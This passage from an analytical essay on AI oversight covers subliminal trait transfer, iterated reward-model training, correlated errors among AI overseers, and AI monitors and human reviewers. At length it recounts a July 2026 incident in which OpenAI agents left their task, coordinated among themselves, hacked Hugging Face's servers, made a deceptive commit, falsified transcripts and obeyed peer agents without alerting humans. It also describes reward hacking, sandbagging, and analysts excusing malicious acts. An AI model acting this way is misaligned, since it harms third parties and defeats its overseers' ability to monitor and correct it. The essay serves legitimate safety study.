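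Researchers have also disagreed about whether the effect is robust. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. They found the effect only with add-ons of a suitable size, and not when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its replies when given the same background instructions as during training, but in only 13% when given none.

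Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison, tuning the learning rate separately for each size of add-on, and found that the transfer became steadily stronger as the add-on got smaller. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, against 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. Training the whole model transferred the trait when they used far more data, and Tang and colleagues observed this in a small model too, so the effect is not just a product of LoRA. Nobody has raised the same objection to Nief and colleagues' finding about context, which suggests that a company might miss an inherited trait by testing under the wrong instructions.

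To avoid side effects, engineers often limit how far training can change a model, but in Feng and colleagues' work, such limits made the side effect stronger.

A teacher model can pass on skills in the same way as a harmless love of owls. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in words, then had it write text without any such exercises. A student with the same base model, trained on that text, reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters, while a control student stayed at 26.6%. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, about the same as its control, although direct training on the task could raise that model's accuracy to 80.9%.

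Tang and colleagues also ran a version closer to oversight, in which the student wrote the text and was trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The student still picked up the teacher's preference, and a few hundred different passages were enough to produce about 90% of the effect. An ordinary AI grader gives a single score, which carries much less information, so it may not pass on its traits as easily.

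Screening the training data is not a dependable defence. In phantom transfer, another experiment that Feng and colleagues describe, the teacher answers ordinary requests and an AI judge removes any answer that hints at the preference. The judge is told exactly which preference to look for, yet the student still acquires it, sometimes even when the two models come from different families. Later studies found faint traces of the preference in the remaining text. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) showed more generally that data can pass an AI screen and still make a model misaligned.

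In the hospital example, the writer's best summaries train the next grader. If the writer and grader share a base model, the grader could inherit tendencies that no doctor would notice in the summaries, and then reward those tendencies in the next writer. These experiments measured only single steps from teacher to student, so the size of any such effect over many rounds is unknown.

### Repeated rounds of training

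Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did test repeated training, over four rounds. In each round, a language model produced new pairs of answers, and a large "gold" reward model, again standing in for people, chose between the answers in each pair. A small reward model learned from these choices, and the language model was then trained to score highly on the small model.

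With a single round of reward model training, long training pushed the gold score below its starting point. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even at the same distance from the original model, because each new reward model had learned from the kind of answers it would score. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained at the end.

Two choices made a large difference. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all earlier rounds, not just the latest, gave the best results. Restarting the language model from its original state in every round was safest. When the researchers continued from the previous round's model, the model could not recover from early over-optimization, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

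In Wolf and colleagues' loop, an unchanging gold model supplied fresh verdicts in every round, and these were correct by definition. Many real loops lack this advantage. If the small reward model had labeled the data for its own successor, no new information about the principal's wishes would have entered the loop. The experiment is therefore good evidence for refreshing an overseer with outside judgments, but it cannot show how fast two models drift without them.

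### Choosing a different overseer

Using a judge from another model family nearly eliminated the transfer of letter counting in *Beyond Owls*, and it should reduce the favouritism that Goel and colleagues found. In their experiments on weak-to-strong training, which covered 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the strong student gained more the less it resembled its weak teacher. This held after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy, though the correlation weakened from −0.85 to −0.35.

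The reason is that a different teacher has different knowledge. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the weak teacher got right but that the strong model got wrong even after training on correct answers. When the strong model was trained on the weak teacher's answers instead, it got 42% of these questions right, so the training had added knowledge and not only drawn out what the model already had.

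But using an overseer from a different company may not change the errors very much. In the largest dataset in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covers 349 models, pairs of models agreed on wrong answers only about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they shared an architecture. Models that shared neither still had most of this overlap in their errors.

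Models also seem to make more similar mistakes as they improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even after the correction for chance. Kim and colleagues also found highly correlated errors among larger and more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. These models date from early 2025 or before, and neither paper shows whether the trend has continued. If it has, a company choosing an overseer faces a tradeoff, because the models capable enough to follow a strong agent's work will be the ones most likely to share its blind spots.

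In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) conclude that when funding research, a somewhat less reliable safeguard can be worth more than a better one if it fails in different circumstances. The same applies to overseers. By Kohli's formula, nine judges with half the average correlation he measured would be worth about 3.5 votes, more than any number of judges of the present kind could provide.

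People are the most obvious source of judgments whose errors differ from the models'. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth 5.8 votes on the questions where the nine models were worth 2.2. But the comparison favors people, because the majority of annotators also defined the right answers, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct. Human verdicts can keep two models from drifting away from what people think, but where people are mostly wrong, as they may be about a very capable agent's work, every overseer that learns from those verdicts will learn the error too.

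## The coordination that arose among OpenAI's agents in July 2026

Designers placed all the judges, graders and panels in these experiments above another model. Turchin thought a control level could also form without a designer, among parts that used to work separately. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems may be an example. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but within about half a day some were assigning work to others.

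### What happened

From July 7, 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit one specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw does not give access to the data. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the programs.

On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, according to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers were instances of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

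Agents had found a shortcut to the right answers within hours, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. They spent days trying to learn about the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face's systems in the hope of finding clues there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the test made no such check, so this work did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI found that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories during the attack.

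Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one. Some instead raised their concerns on the message board, which they treated as a reasonable authority.

### How the agents organised themselves

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, which let it work longer. The founder sent it full notes so that it could take over. The new agent soon complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and began assigning work.

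Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and had fallen to about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators were busier. Agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Of 30 randomly chosen runs, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

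One project involved several steps of delegation. Agents had begun a series of experiments on the scorer, which an agent could complete only as its own run ended. The experiments had largely stopped by the end of July 9. The coordinator then made them a priority, put other agents in charge, and told those agents to recruit others whose budgets were nearly used up. Several attempts failed on July 10. Early on July 11, a recruit with technical help from half a dozen others sent back a small piece of information about how the scorer ran.

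Volunteers for such experiments risked failing their own tasks. One agent promised to take part in a risky test and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would help hundreds of agents, and the first agent seems to have given in. But the agent that first proposed the scorer experiments abandoned its own experiment at the last minute because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the value of the result.

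The agents also developed shared rules. They used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO or STOP to block an action, and an "owner" was responsible for a piece of shared work. In one case a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no veto came. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

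The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another found that someone had changed its shared work despite a HOLD. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that another had ignored its requests to pause. After a case of mistaken identity on July 13, agents began signing important messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, though at least one recipient appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

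### Was it a new control level?

Neither investigation used cybernetic theory, so applying the checklist for a new control level to these agents goes beyond what the investigators concluded.

The agents' activity could have developed differently. They moved between projects, and on July 11 hundreds of them switched to the attack within hours.

There is also good evidence that some messages changed what agents did. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it doubted it was allowed to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first resumed. When an agent suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea on ethical grounds and the first dropped it. The scorer experiments restarted after the coordinator took them up.

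The agents' assignments explain much less about why they joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
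| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Judging by the messages, the agents seem to have used the board mainly to exchange information. Of the messages that investigators could sort by label, more than half shared information or ideas and over a quarter were questions or requests. Only 5% or 6% were labelled as holds, plans, claims of ownership or other coordination, although agents probably sent some orders under other labels.

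The coordinators had little control over the production of agents. OpenAI's researchers started the runs, and the closest the agents came was persuading one another to end a run early. However, OpenAI found that agents had improvised message boards during training in May, and that training then reinforced the habit. An arrangement among agents that raised their scores could therefore have shaped later versions of the model, but only through OpenAI's training algorithm.

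A control level should also bring activity back on course after a disturbance. The teammate that restored the missing file did this on a small scale, but nothing did it for the agents' work as a whole. The first coordinator had not made Hugging Face a priority, but when another agent found a way in, hundreds of agents left its projects and other projects to join the attack. Instead of calling them back, the coordinator sent out some assignments for the attack. The rules controlled a few details in Joslyn's strong sense, but the overall direction changed with each discovery.

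It is harder to say whether the coordinators were decoupled from the agents they directed. The first coordinator chose its own priorities, so the other agents did not simply dictate its responses. But it was an ordinary agent with an ExploitGym task, and it got most of its information from the board it was trying to organise. Any agent could call a HOLD, which resembles Bich and colleagues' dynamic stability, where no dedicated part regulates the system.

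On this evidence, control levels formed over particular pieces of work, with assignment, specialisation and shared rules, but no single level controlled all 1,200 agents. By Turchin and Joslyn's looser standard, the message board could still be the start of a metasystem transition.

The arrangement also lacked reliable enforcement. Recruiters could press an agent to keep a promise, but an agent that ignored a HOLD seems to have faced little more than complaints, whereas honeybee workers remove the eggs of workers that cheat. The agents may have needed less policing, because Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding. The honeybee formula predicts this for perfectly related workers, and nearly all these agents were copies of one model. But four days is a short time for free riders to appear, and many of the agents that took risks for the group believed they had already spoiled their own chances.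 One that still had a very large budget concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

The agents' habit of coordinating and the material they wrote both outlasted particular agents. On July 6 OpenAI replaced the service the agents had been using to communicate, which erased their earlier board, but they had a new one two days later. A later group of agents rediscovered the July board and took up the practice of signing messages. On July 19, according to OpenAI, agents based on a different internal model used material left by earlier ones to regain administrator access to one of the company's systems. A coordinator's authority, however, seems to have ended with its run, except when the founder handed over to its successor.

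### The same problem, many times over

A simpler explanation is that the agents shared a problem and each found the same way around it. When an accident blocks a motorway, hundreds of drivers may leave by the same exit without anyone directing them.

OpenAI's figures fit this well. Only 22% of the tasks (198 of 898) were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that could reason longer about their task were also more likely to join the board.

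Copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas in similar situations. Agents had started another message board about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder apparently didn't know about it. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. No agents used the first, but others copied the second, so this convention, at least, spread by the kind of trial and error that Turchin described.

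*Deviant Machines* (2026) contrasts three accounts of the attack. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted the solutions, METR's investigators stressed the agents' curiosity about the scorer, and OpenAI stressed their belief that a right answer was not enough. All three accounts assume that the agents wanted to pass the test, and none requires a new control level to explain the attack.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a partial replication, supports the same conclusion. A single configuration line mentioning a shared message board was enough for agents that could not finish their tasks to start coordinating on it. None of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so the agents asking for help never got a key.

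An impossible task may not be enough by itself to make agents coordinate, though. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) recreated four steps of the incident with publicly available models and simulated peers. The hardest step to elicit was asking other agents for help, which became much more common when the researchers told the model it had been trained to collaborate with other agents. Models also differed greatly in how often they reasoned about their peers. One version of the Chinese model GLM did so in 2% of runs of a related test, and the next version did so in 92%.

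OpenAI had trained its research model for persistence and collaboration, and agents had an approved tool for working together during that training. OpenAI believes the improvised message boards grew out of it. Although OpenAI did not design the agents' organisation, it trained them in habits from which one could form.

A shared incentive and a trained habit together explain why the agents gathered and what they were looking for. The incentive accounts for most of the gathering. These two factors do not fully explain why a particular agent waited, resumed or changed projects when it did. Control by other agents explains some of that behavior. An agent trained to cooperate may be more willing to obey a HOLD, but another agent still has to issue it.

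### Agent teams in controlled studies

Researchers have also let groups of agents organise themselves on ordinary tasks. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), groups of 4 to 64 agents chose their own roles and kept inventing new ones instead of settling into fixed positions. Groups of eight used 5,006 different role names over the study, and in groups of 64, 54% of role names appeared only once. In one experiment, 60 agents did not contribute, 38 of them because they had chosen to withdraw.

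These groups stayed fairly flat, with no more than two layers of management even at 64 agents. OpenAI's agents sometimes had a similar structure, in which a coordinator directed recruiters, who found volunteers. Nobody has measured how many layers the whole board had, and agents often delegated further. Still, the study makes it less surprising that some hierarchy appeared among 1,200 agents without anyone designing it. It also suggests that such roles may last only as long as the task.

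Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested whether a team of agents needs a manager. Their agents worked for 12 hours on tasks such as speeding up a program or completing a formal proof. Team members shared a forum but had no roles, manager or assigned work. On a machine-learning task, teams of ten averaged 79.0 points, while the best of ten agents working alone averaged 69.1. Teams outperformed the best lone agent on 8 of 12 tasks. When the researchers made one member a manager that assigned the work, the teams generally did worse.

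This weakens one argument for a new control level in the OpenAI case. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents reached milestones that even a long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Sharing discoveries may explain much of that, because sharing alone improved the teams in the experiment. The scorer experiments are an exception, because some agents had to give up their runs while others waited for the results. But even this requires only volunteers and a place to post.

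On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried large teams, scores fell when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. The hundreds of agents attacking Hugging Face may likewise have achieved less than their number suggests. Wijk and colleagues found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped or distracted the agents, and warned that their AI analysts might have exaggerated the coordination.

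### What one incident can establish

One case is enough to show that agents their developer meant to isolate can begin to divide work, delegate it and follow common rules within a day. Companies can no longer assume that thousands of agents started separately will act independently.

One incident is not enough to estimate how often such coordination happens. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents took part, but they read the same board and influenced one another, so they count as one trial. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes about 18,000 posts on a public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems, some of them exchanging answers and ways around restrictions. Wijk and colleagues write that improvised message boards have also turned up in incidents involving other companies' agents. Together with the boards that appeared during OpenAI's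 training, these cases make it unlikely that the incident was a freak accident, but estimating a rate would also require knowing how many groups of agents had the same chance and did not take it.

A single case is also poor evidence about causes. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* points out that seeing agents converge on one board does not show why they did. Early on July 12, many runs stopped at the same moment, creating something close to a natural experiment. The stopped runs included all eleven agents that the AI analysts had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators, and activity on the board then fell sharply. This would be strong evidence that the other agents depended on the coordinators if only the coordinators had stopped. But many of the workers stopped too, and the attack had by then produced little that helped with the scorer.

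Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving many groups of agents impossible but harmless tasks in a secure environment. Each group would have a message board, and in half the groups the researchers would block every assignment and HOLD while letting other information through. If those groups divided their work as well as the others, a common incentive and shared information would be enough to explain the coordination. The researchers could also remove only the coordinator from some groups partway through, to see whether another agent took its place.

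## AI monitors and auditors in use

Much of what the public knows about how OpenAI's agents coordinated comes from AI analysts, because roughly 1,300 long transcripts were too many for three investigators to read themselves. The analysts were overseers working on real records rather than test material, and Wijk and colleagues described the analysts' failings in unusual detail.

### The analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

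One GPT-5.6 Sol analyst often managed a large hierarchy of other analysts that searched the records, and it then picked out a few passages for the investigators to read. Over the investigators' three visits, OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

At that speed, the analysts could in principle have read all the transcripts once in about 16 minutes, if the transcripts averaged five million tokens each. Combining what they read was much harder. Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that a single analyst could take in only a tiny fraction of the material. He added that AI models may have trouble getting informative work out of the models they delegate to, which is the loss between levels that Heylighen and Joslyn warned about.

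The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, so the investigators had too many reports to check as well as too many transcripts. The reports were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One analyst left a lot of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

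The analysts' habit of adopting the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing was harder to correct. During the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote up this episode did not make clear that the agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators had another analyst review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have *overstated* how concerning the behaviour was. It reasoned that the agent had approval from the message board and that, for all the agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved too.

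The second analyst had thus treated the attackers' message board as an authority whose approval counted, which is a form of capture. Adding a second overseer made the problem worse, presumably because both analysts were instances of the same model. The investigators saw no sign that either analyst was lying. However, some of the attacking agents were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wijk and colleagues were not confident that they would have noticed if an analyst had deliberately misled them.

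The investigators' account of who posted what, and when, is more reliable than their account of why, because it does not depend on an analyst's viewpoint and they could check it. To test whether their records were complete, they chose 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They also compared their reconstructed times for the agents' actions with 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied.

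Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot.

Greenblatt drew a broad conclusion from the experience. In his judgment, the difficulty of understanding incidents and overseeing agents is growing faster than the help that more capable AI provides. The analysts were about as capable as the agents they studied, yet the investigators did not learn about the first coordinator or the structure of the agents' projects until their last visit. Greenblatt also listed several circumstances that made this case easier than future ones may be:

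- The agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language.
- Future incidents may involve far more activity, such as teams of agents running whole companies.
- The agents were not generally much more capable than people.
- The investigators had no strong reason to think that their analysts would sabotage the work.

He did the work himself, but his view rests mainly on one investigation, and nobody has measured either of the two rates he compares. Part of the delay also had a simpler cause, since the investigators received a much more complete set of transcripts only for their last visit. The case still shows that a narrow capability gap is not enough for good oversight when the overseer has to piece together a story from a thousand sources.

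AISI's pre-release tests of models provide broader evidence in the same direction. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues found in these tests that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Auditing transcripts with known answers

The METR investigators could not work out how often their analysts were wrong, because they had no correct answers to compare against. Hall and Thompson avoided this problem by using MALT, a collection of transcripts in which METR's human reviewers had already labelled misbehaviour. The transcripts come from AI agents working on METR's own test tasks, many of them in software and AI research.

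The auditors had to find two kinds of misbehaviour, reward hacking and sandbagging. In this test, reward hacking means trying to cheat on a task, for example by tampering with the scoring. Sandbagging means hiding an ability, perhaps because the agent expects a penalty for having dangerous skills.

Hall and Thompson repeated METR's earlier test with two of its original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and added newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. They kept METR's prompt almost unchanged to keep the results comparable. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the work. Different wording would probably have avoided the refusals, but a company that upgrades its auditor could run into the same problem.

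Auditors can be more or less quick to raise an alarm, so comparing them requires a fixed false-positive rate, the share of harmless transcripts wrongly flagged. At a 5% rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the test, gives about 98% for reward hacking and 71–81% for sandbagging.

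These are good results, but some of the cases were easy. In one, OpenAI's o3 model changed the function that scored its work and wrote in its chain of thought that the official scorer would now accept every submission. Every auditor recognised this as reward hacking. An agent that cheated without describing it so plainly would be a harder test.

The sandbagging figure has a different weakness, because researchers typically produced these cases by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning. A model that decided for itself to hide an ability might leave different traces, or fewer. For both kinds of misbehaviour, the auditors are also scored against human labels, so the test cannot reveal anything that the reviewers and the auditors both missed.

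### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company has a million transcripts, of which 1,000 contain reward hacking, and an auditor flags 98% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 980 transcripts correctly and 49,950 incorrectly, so only about 2% of its flags would be right.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the misbehaviour is. In the next table, the auditor and the total of one million transcripts stay the same, and only the number of bad transcripts changes.

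| Bad transcripts | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 98,000 | 45,000 | 68.5% |
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 49,500 | 16.5% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 98 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

OpenTools reports about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which would make 40% of the flags correct. This auditor would produce that ratio if about 3.3% of the transcripts were bad. A company whose agents misbehave less often would get more false alarms per real catch from the same auditor.

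Even the auditor whose flags are right only 2% of the time saves work. At ten minutes per flag, people would need about 8,500 hours to check its 50,930 flags, compared with nearly 167,000 hours to read everything. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. The company could make the auditor flag less readily, but it would then miss more real cases.

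Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not feasible where a company has to catch nearly every case. They consider the same auditors extremely useful for estimating how common a kind of misbehaviour is. One can subtract the expected false alarms from the total and correct for missed cases.

Estimating the number of bad transcripts from an assumed false-positive rate works well for common problems and badly for rare ones. If 1,000 transcripts in a million are bad, nearly all the flags are false alarms, so a small error in the assumed rate greatly changes the estimate. If the true rate were 5.1% and the company assumed 5%, it would estimate about 2,100 bad transcripts instead of 1,000. Checking some of the flags by hand is safer. A random sample of 500 flags would take about 83 hours to read and contain around ten real cases, enough to estimate that the auditor had caught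 between 400 and 1,600 bad transcripts. That range is wide, but it may be enough to show whether a new agent behaves ten times worse than the last.

AISI took similar precautions when it used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives and estimated how much it missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had found. They treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds because it may have missed some cases. This is reasonable as long as few false positives remain, since each one raises the count.

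### How developers monitor their own agents

AI developers increasingly use agents for their own research and model training, where a badly behaved agent could do more damage than in a benchmark. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement. An AI monitor reads the agents' transcripts and flags suspicious activity, and human reviewers judge the flags and decide what to do. "Offline" means the monitor reads the transcripts afterwards instead of approving each action in advance, so this is oversight in Manheim and Homewood's sense.

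OpenAI has a more elaborate system, which it describes in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It has four automated layers, with people responding above them:

1. Activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal activity.
2. A model that reviews what the agent has done.
3. An agent that investigates.
4. A further automated investigation.

The benefit of several layers depends on how they are connected. Suppose that each of four layers passes up only the transcripts it finds suspicious, and a person sees only those that get through all four. If every layer passes on 95% of the bad transcripts and 20% of the harmless ones, and their errors are independent, then about 81% of the bad ones and 0.16% of the harmless ones reach a person. For a million transcripts with 1,000 bad ones, that is about 815 real cases and 1,600 false alarms.

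Those invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. A third of the flags would now be right, instead of one in 50, but the system would miss 185 bad transcripts instead of 20. In this arrangement, a warning has to pass through each layer in turn. If the upper layers all tended to find agents' explanations convincing, they would dismiss the same cases, much as the second analyst excused what the first had already played down.

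OpenAI evaluates its system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of its current internal traffic, and red-teaming. Each method covers a weakness of another. Recorded incidents are real, but they involve past agents and only include what someone noticed. Simulated attacks can include things no agent has yet done, but only if the testers think of them. An audit of current traffic may turn up something that nobody thought to simulate.

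OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring as one of the company's safeguards, alongside alignment, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) and measures that block actions. A sandbox is a constraint in Ashby's sense, and the July 2026 incident showed how much the monitors may have to deal with when a sandbox fails to isolate the model.

### What an outsider would have to check

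OpenAI's account describes what the company has built, and outsiders have little basis for judging how well it works. In November 2026, monika_j and Hobbhahn proposed a way to find out on behalf of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Independent evaluators would work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitoring. Three of the six proposed claims concern the monitors themselves:

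- Coverage: monitors run everywhere the developer uses its models internally.
- Capability: if agents began operating inside the company without its authorisation, the monitors would detect it.
- Trust: the developer can trust the monitors.

A failure of any one of these could make the other two ineffective. If monitors covered 90% of internal use and would catch 80% of the serious cases within it, the developer would detect at best 72% of all serious cases. The figure could be much lower, because misbehaviour may be concentrated in unmonitored use, just as the Asian honeybees lay their eggs in colonies without policing.

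Coverage should be the easiest to establish, since evaluators could compare a list of where agents run with a list of where monitors run. Capability is harder because real cases are rare and simulated ones may not resemble them. Trust may be the hardest. Wijk and colleagues worked closely with their analysts for six days and still could not rule out that some had misled them.

The proposal covers whether the developer would notice an agent subverting a monitor and disclose the incident appropriately. It deliberately excludes containment, such as sandboxes and blocking. A developer could therefore satisfy all six claims and still suffer serious harm if an agent did the damage before anyone responded.

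Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a trial in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to subvert the means of controlling them, whether this happens in tests or in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that explanation, a favourable report would be worth little, because readers could not tell what the evaluators were unable to see.

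The pilot should produce better evidence than a company's own description, but its evaluators are less independent than the auditors in Gujarat, whom researchers assigned to plants at random. OpenAI agreed to admit these particular evaluators, and a developer with more to hide could refuse.

Earlier joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI is also relevant to drift. It found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. A monitor that applied the grader's standard would not detect that such a model was serving its overseer at the expense of its principal.

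### The people above the monitors

In all these arrangements, a person eventually has to decide what to do about an alarm. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the person gets worse at this job by doing it.

The idea goes back to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does by itself, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is happening. The operator then has to step in only when something has gone badly wrong, which is when skill and knowledge of the situation matter most.

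Agents make oversight harder because the overseer is often also the user, who wants the task finished. Agents also ask for permission repeatedly, and after enough requests people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. People keep using such shortcuts because they usually work.

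The false alarms in the earlier example would have a similar effect. When only 2% of flags are correct, a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 98% of the time. A reviewer who checked 48 flags a day would see about one real case a day on average, and might go several days without seeing any.

Careless approvals can also affect training. If a developer treats approval as a sign of success, training may favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make scrutiny even harder, so the next round of approvals is less informative still. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the human rater can become "the exploitable part of the reward channel". This is the same problem as in the hospital example, except that the grader is now a person. It could also affect a monitor if a company retrained it on its reviewers' decisions,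 because every real case that a reviewer had carelessly dismissed would train the monitor not to flag similar cases.

They describe this loop as a possibility, and some parts of it are better supported than others. Decades of research on automation support the claim that people are poor at watching a system that rarely fails. The evidence that AI use erodes skills is newer and less direct. It includes developers' own reports and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this evidence shows how quickly people who oversee agents for a living become worse at overseeing them.

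### What designers and employers can do

Mitchell and colleagues divide the remedies between the developers of agents and the organisations that use them. Developers can add friction to an agent's interface. For example, it could prompt reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, which also fits Recchia and colleagues' results. At an important decision, it could prompt them to state what evidence would change their mind.

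Friction at every step would only produce more fatigue, so they also propose asking people less often. A developer can specify in advance which actions need approval, let software check whatever requires no judgement, and have the agent complete a whole unit of work before a person reviews it. A person who reviews a finished unit, however, cannot stop its first harmful action.

Employers can schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They can also make sure the reviewer does not benefit from approving the output. Paying the auditors in Gujarat from a central pool followed the same principle, which is also a reason not to make a developer with a deadline the only reviewer of the agent's code.

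Planting known errors in an agent's output may be the most useful of these suggestions, because it measures whether oversight is working. Suppose a company adds two planted cases to the 48 flags a reviewer checks each day. After 20 working days the reviewer has seen 40 planted cases, and if they missed ten, the company knows that they miss roughly a quarter of such cases. It can then arrange a break or more training before the reviewer misses a real one. Planted cases also make problems seem less rare, which may help the reviewer stay alert. But they have to resemble real misbehaviour, or reviewers will learn to recognise only the tests.

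Some critics expect people to adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise partway through a long plan. Other critics think better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that an explanation still needs a reader with the attention and expertise to notice when it is wrong.

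They acknowledge that their own remedies have drawbacks too. There is some evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. Measuring how long reviewers spend on each decision is a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know about it may leave a case open without reading it. Much of the list comes from research on earlier kinds of automation, and they call for studies of how well the remedies work with agents.

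They also mention "guardian agents", which would watch how a person and an agent interact and alert the person when oversight seemed to be weakening. This would place another AI overseer above the people at the top of the hierarchy. It might help a tired reviewer, but the company would have to test the guardian with staged lapses of attention, as it tests the reviewer with planted errors.
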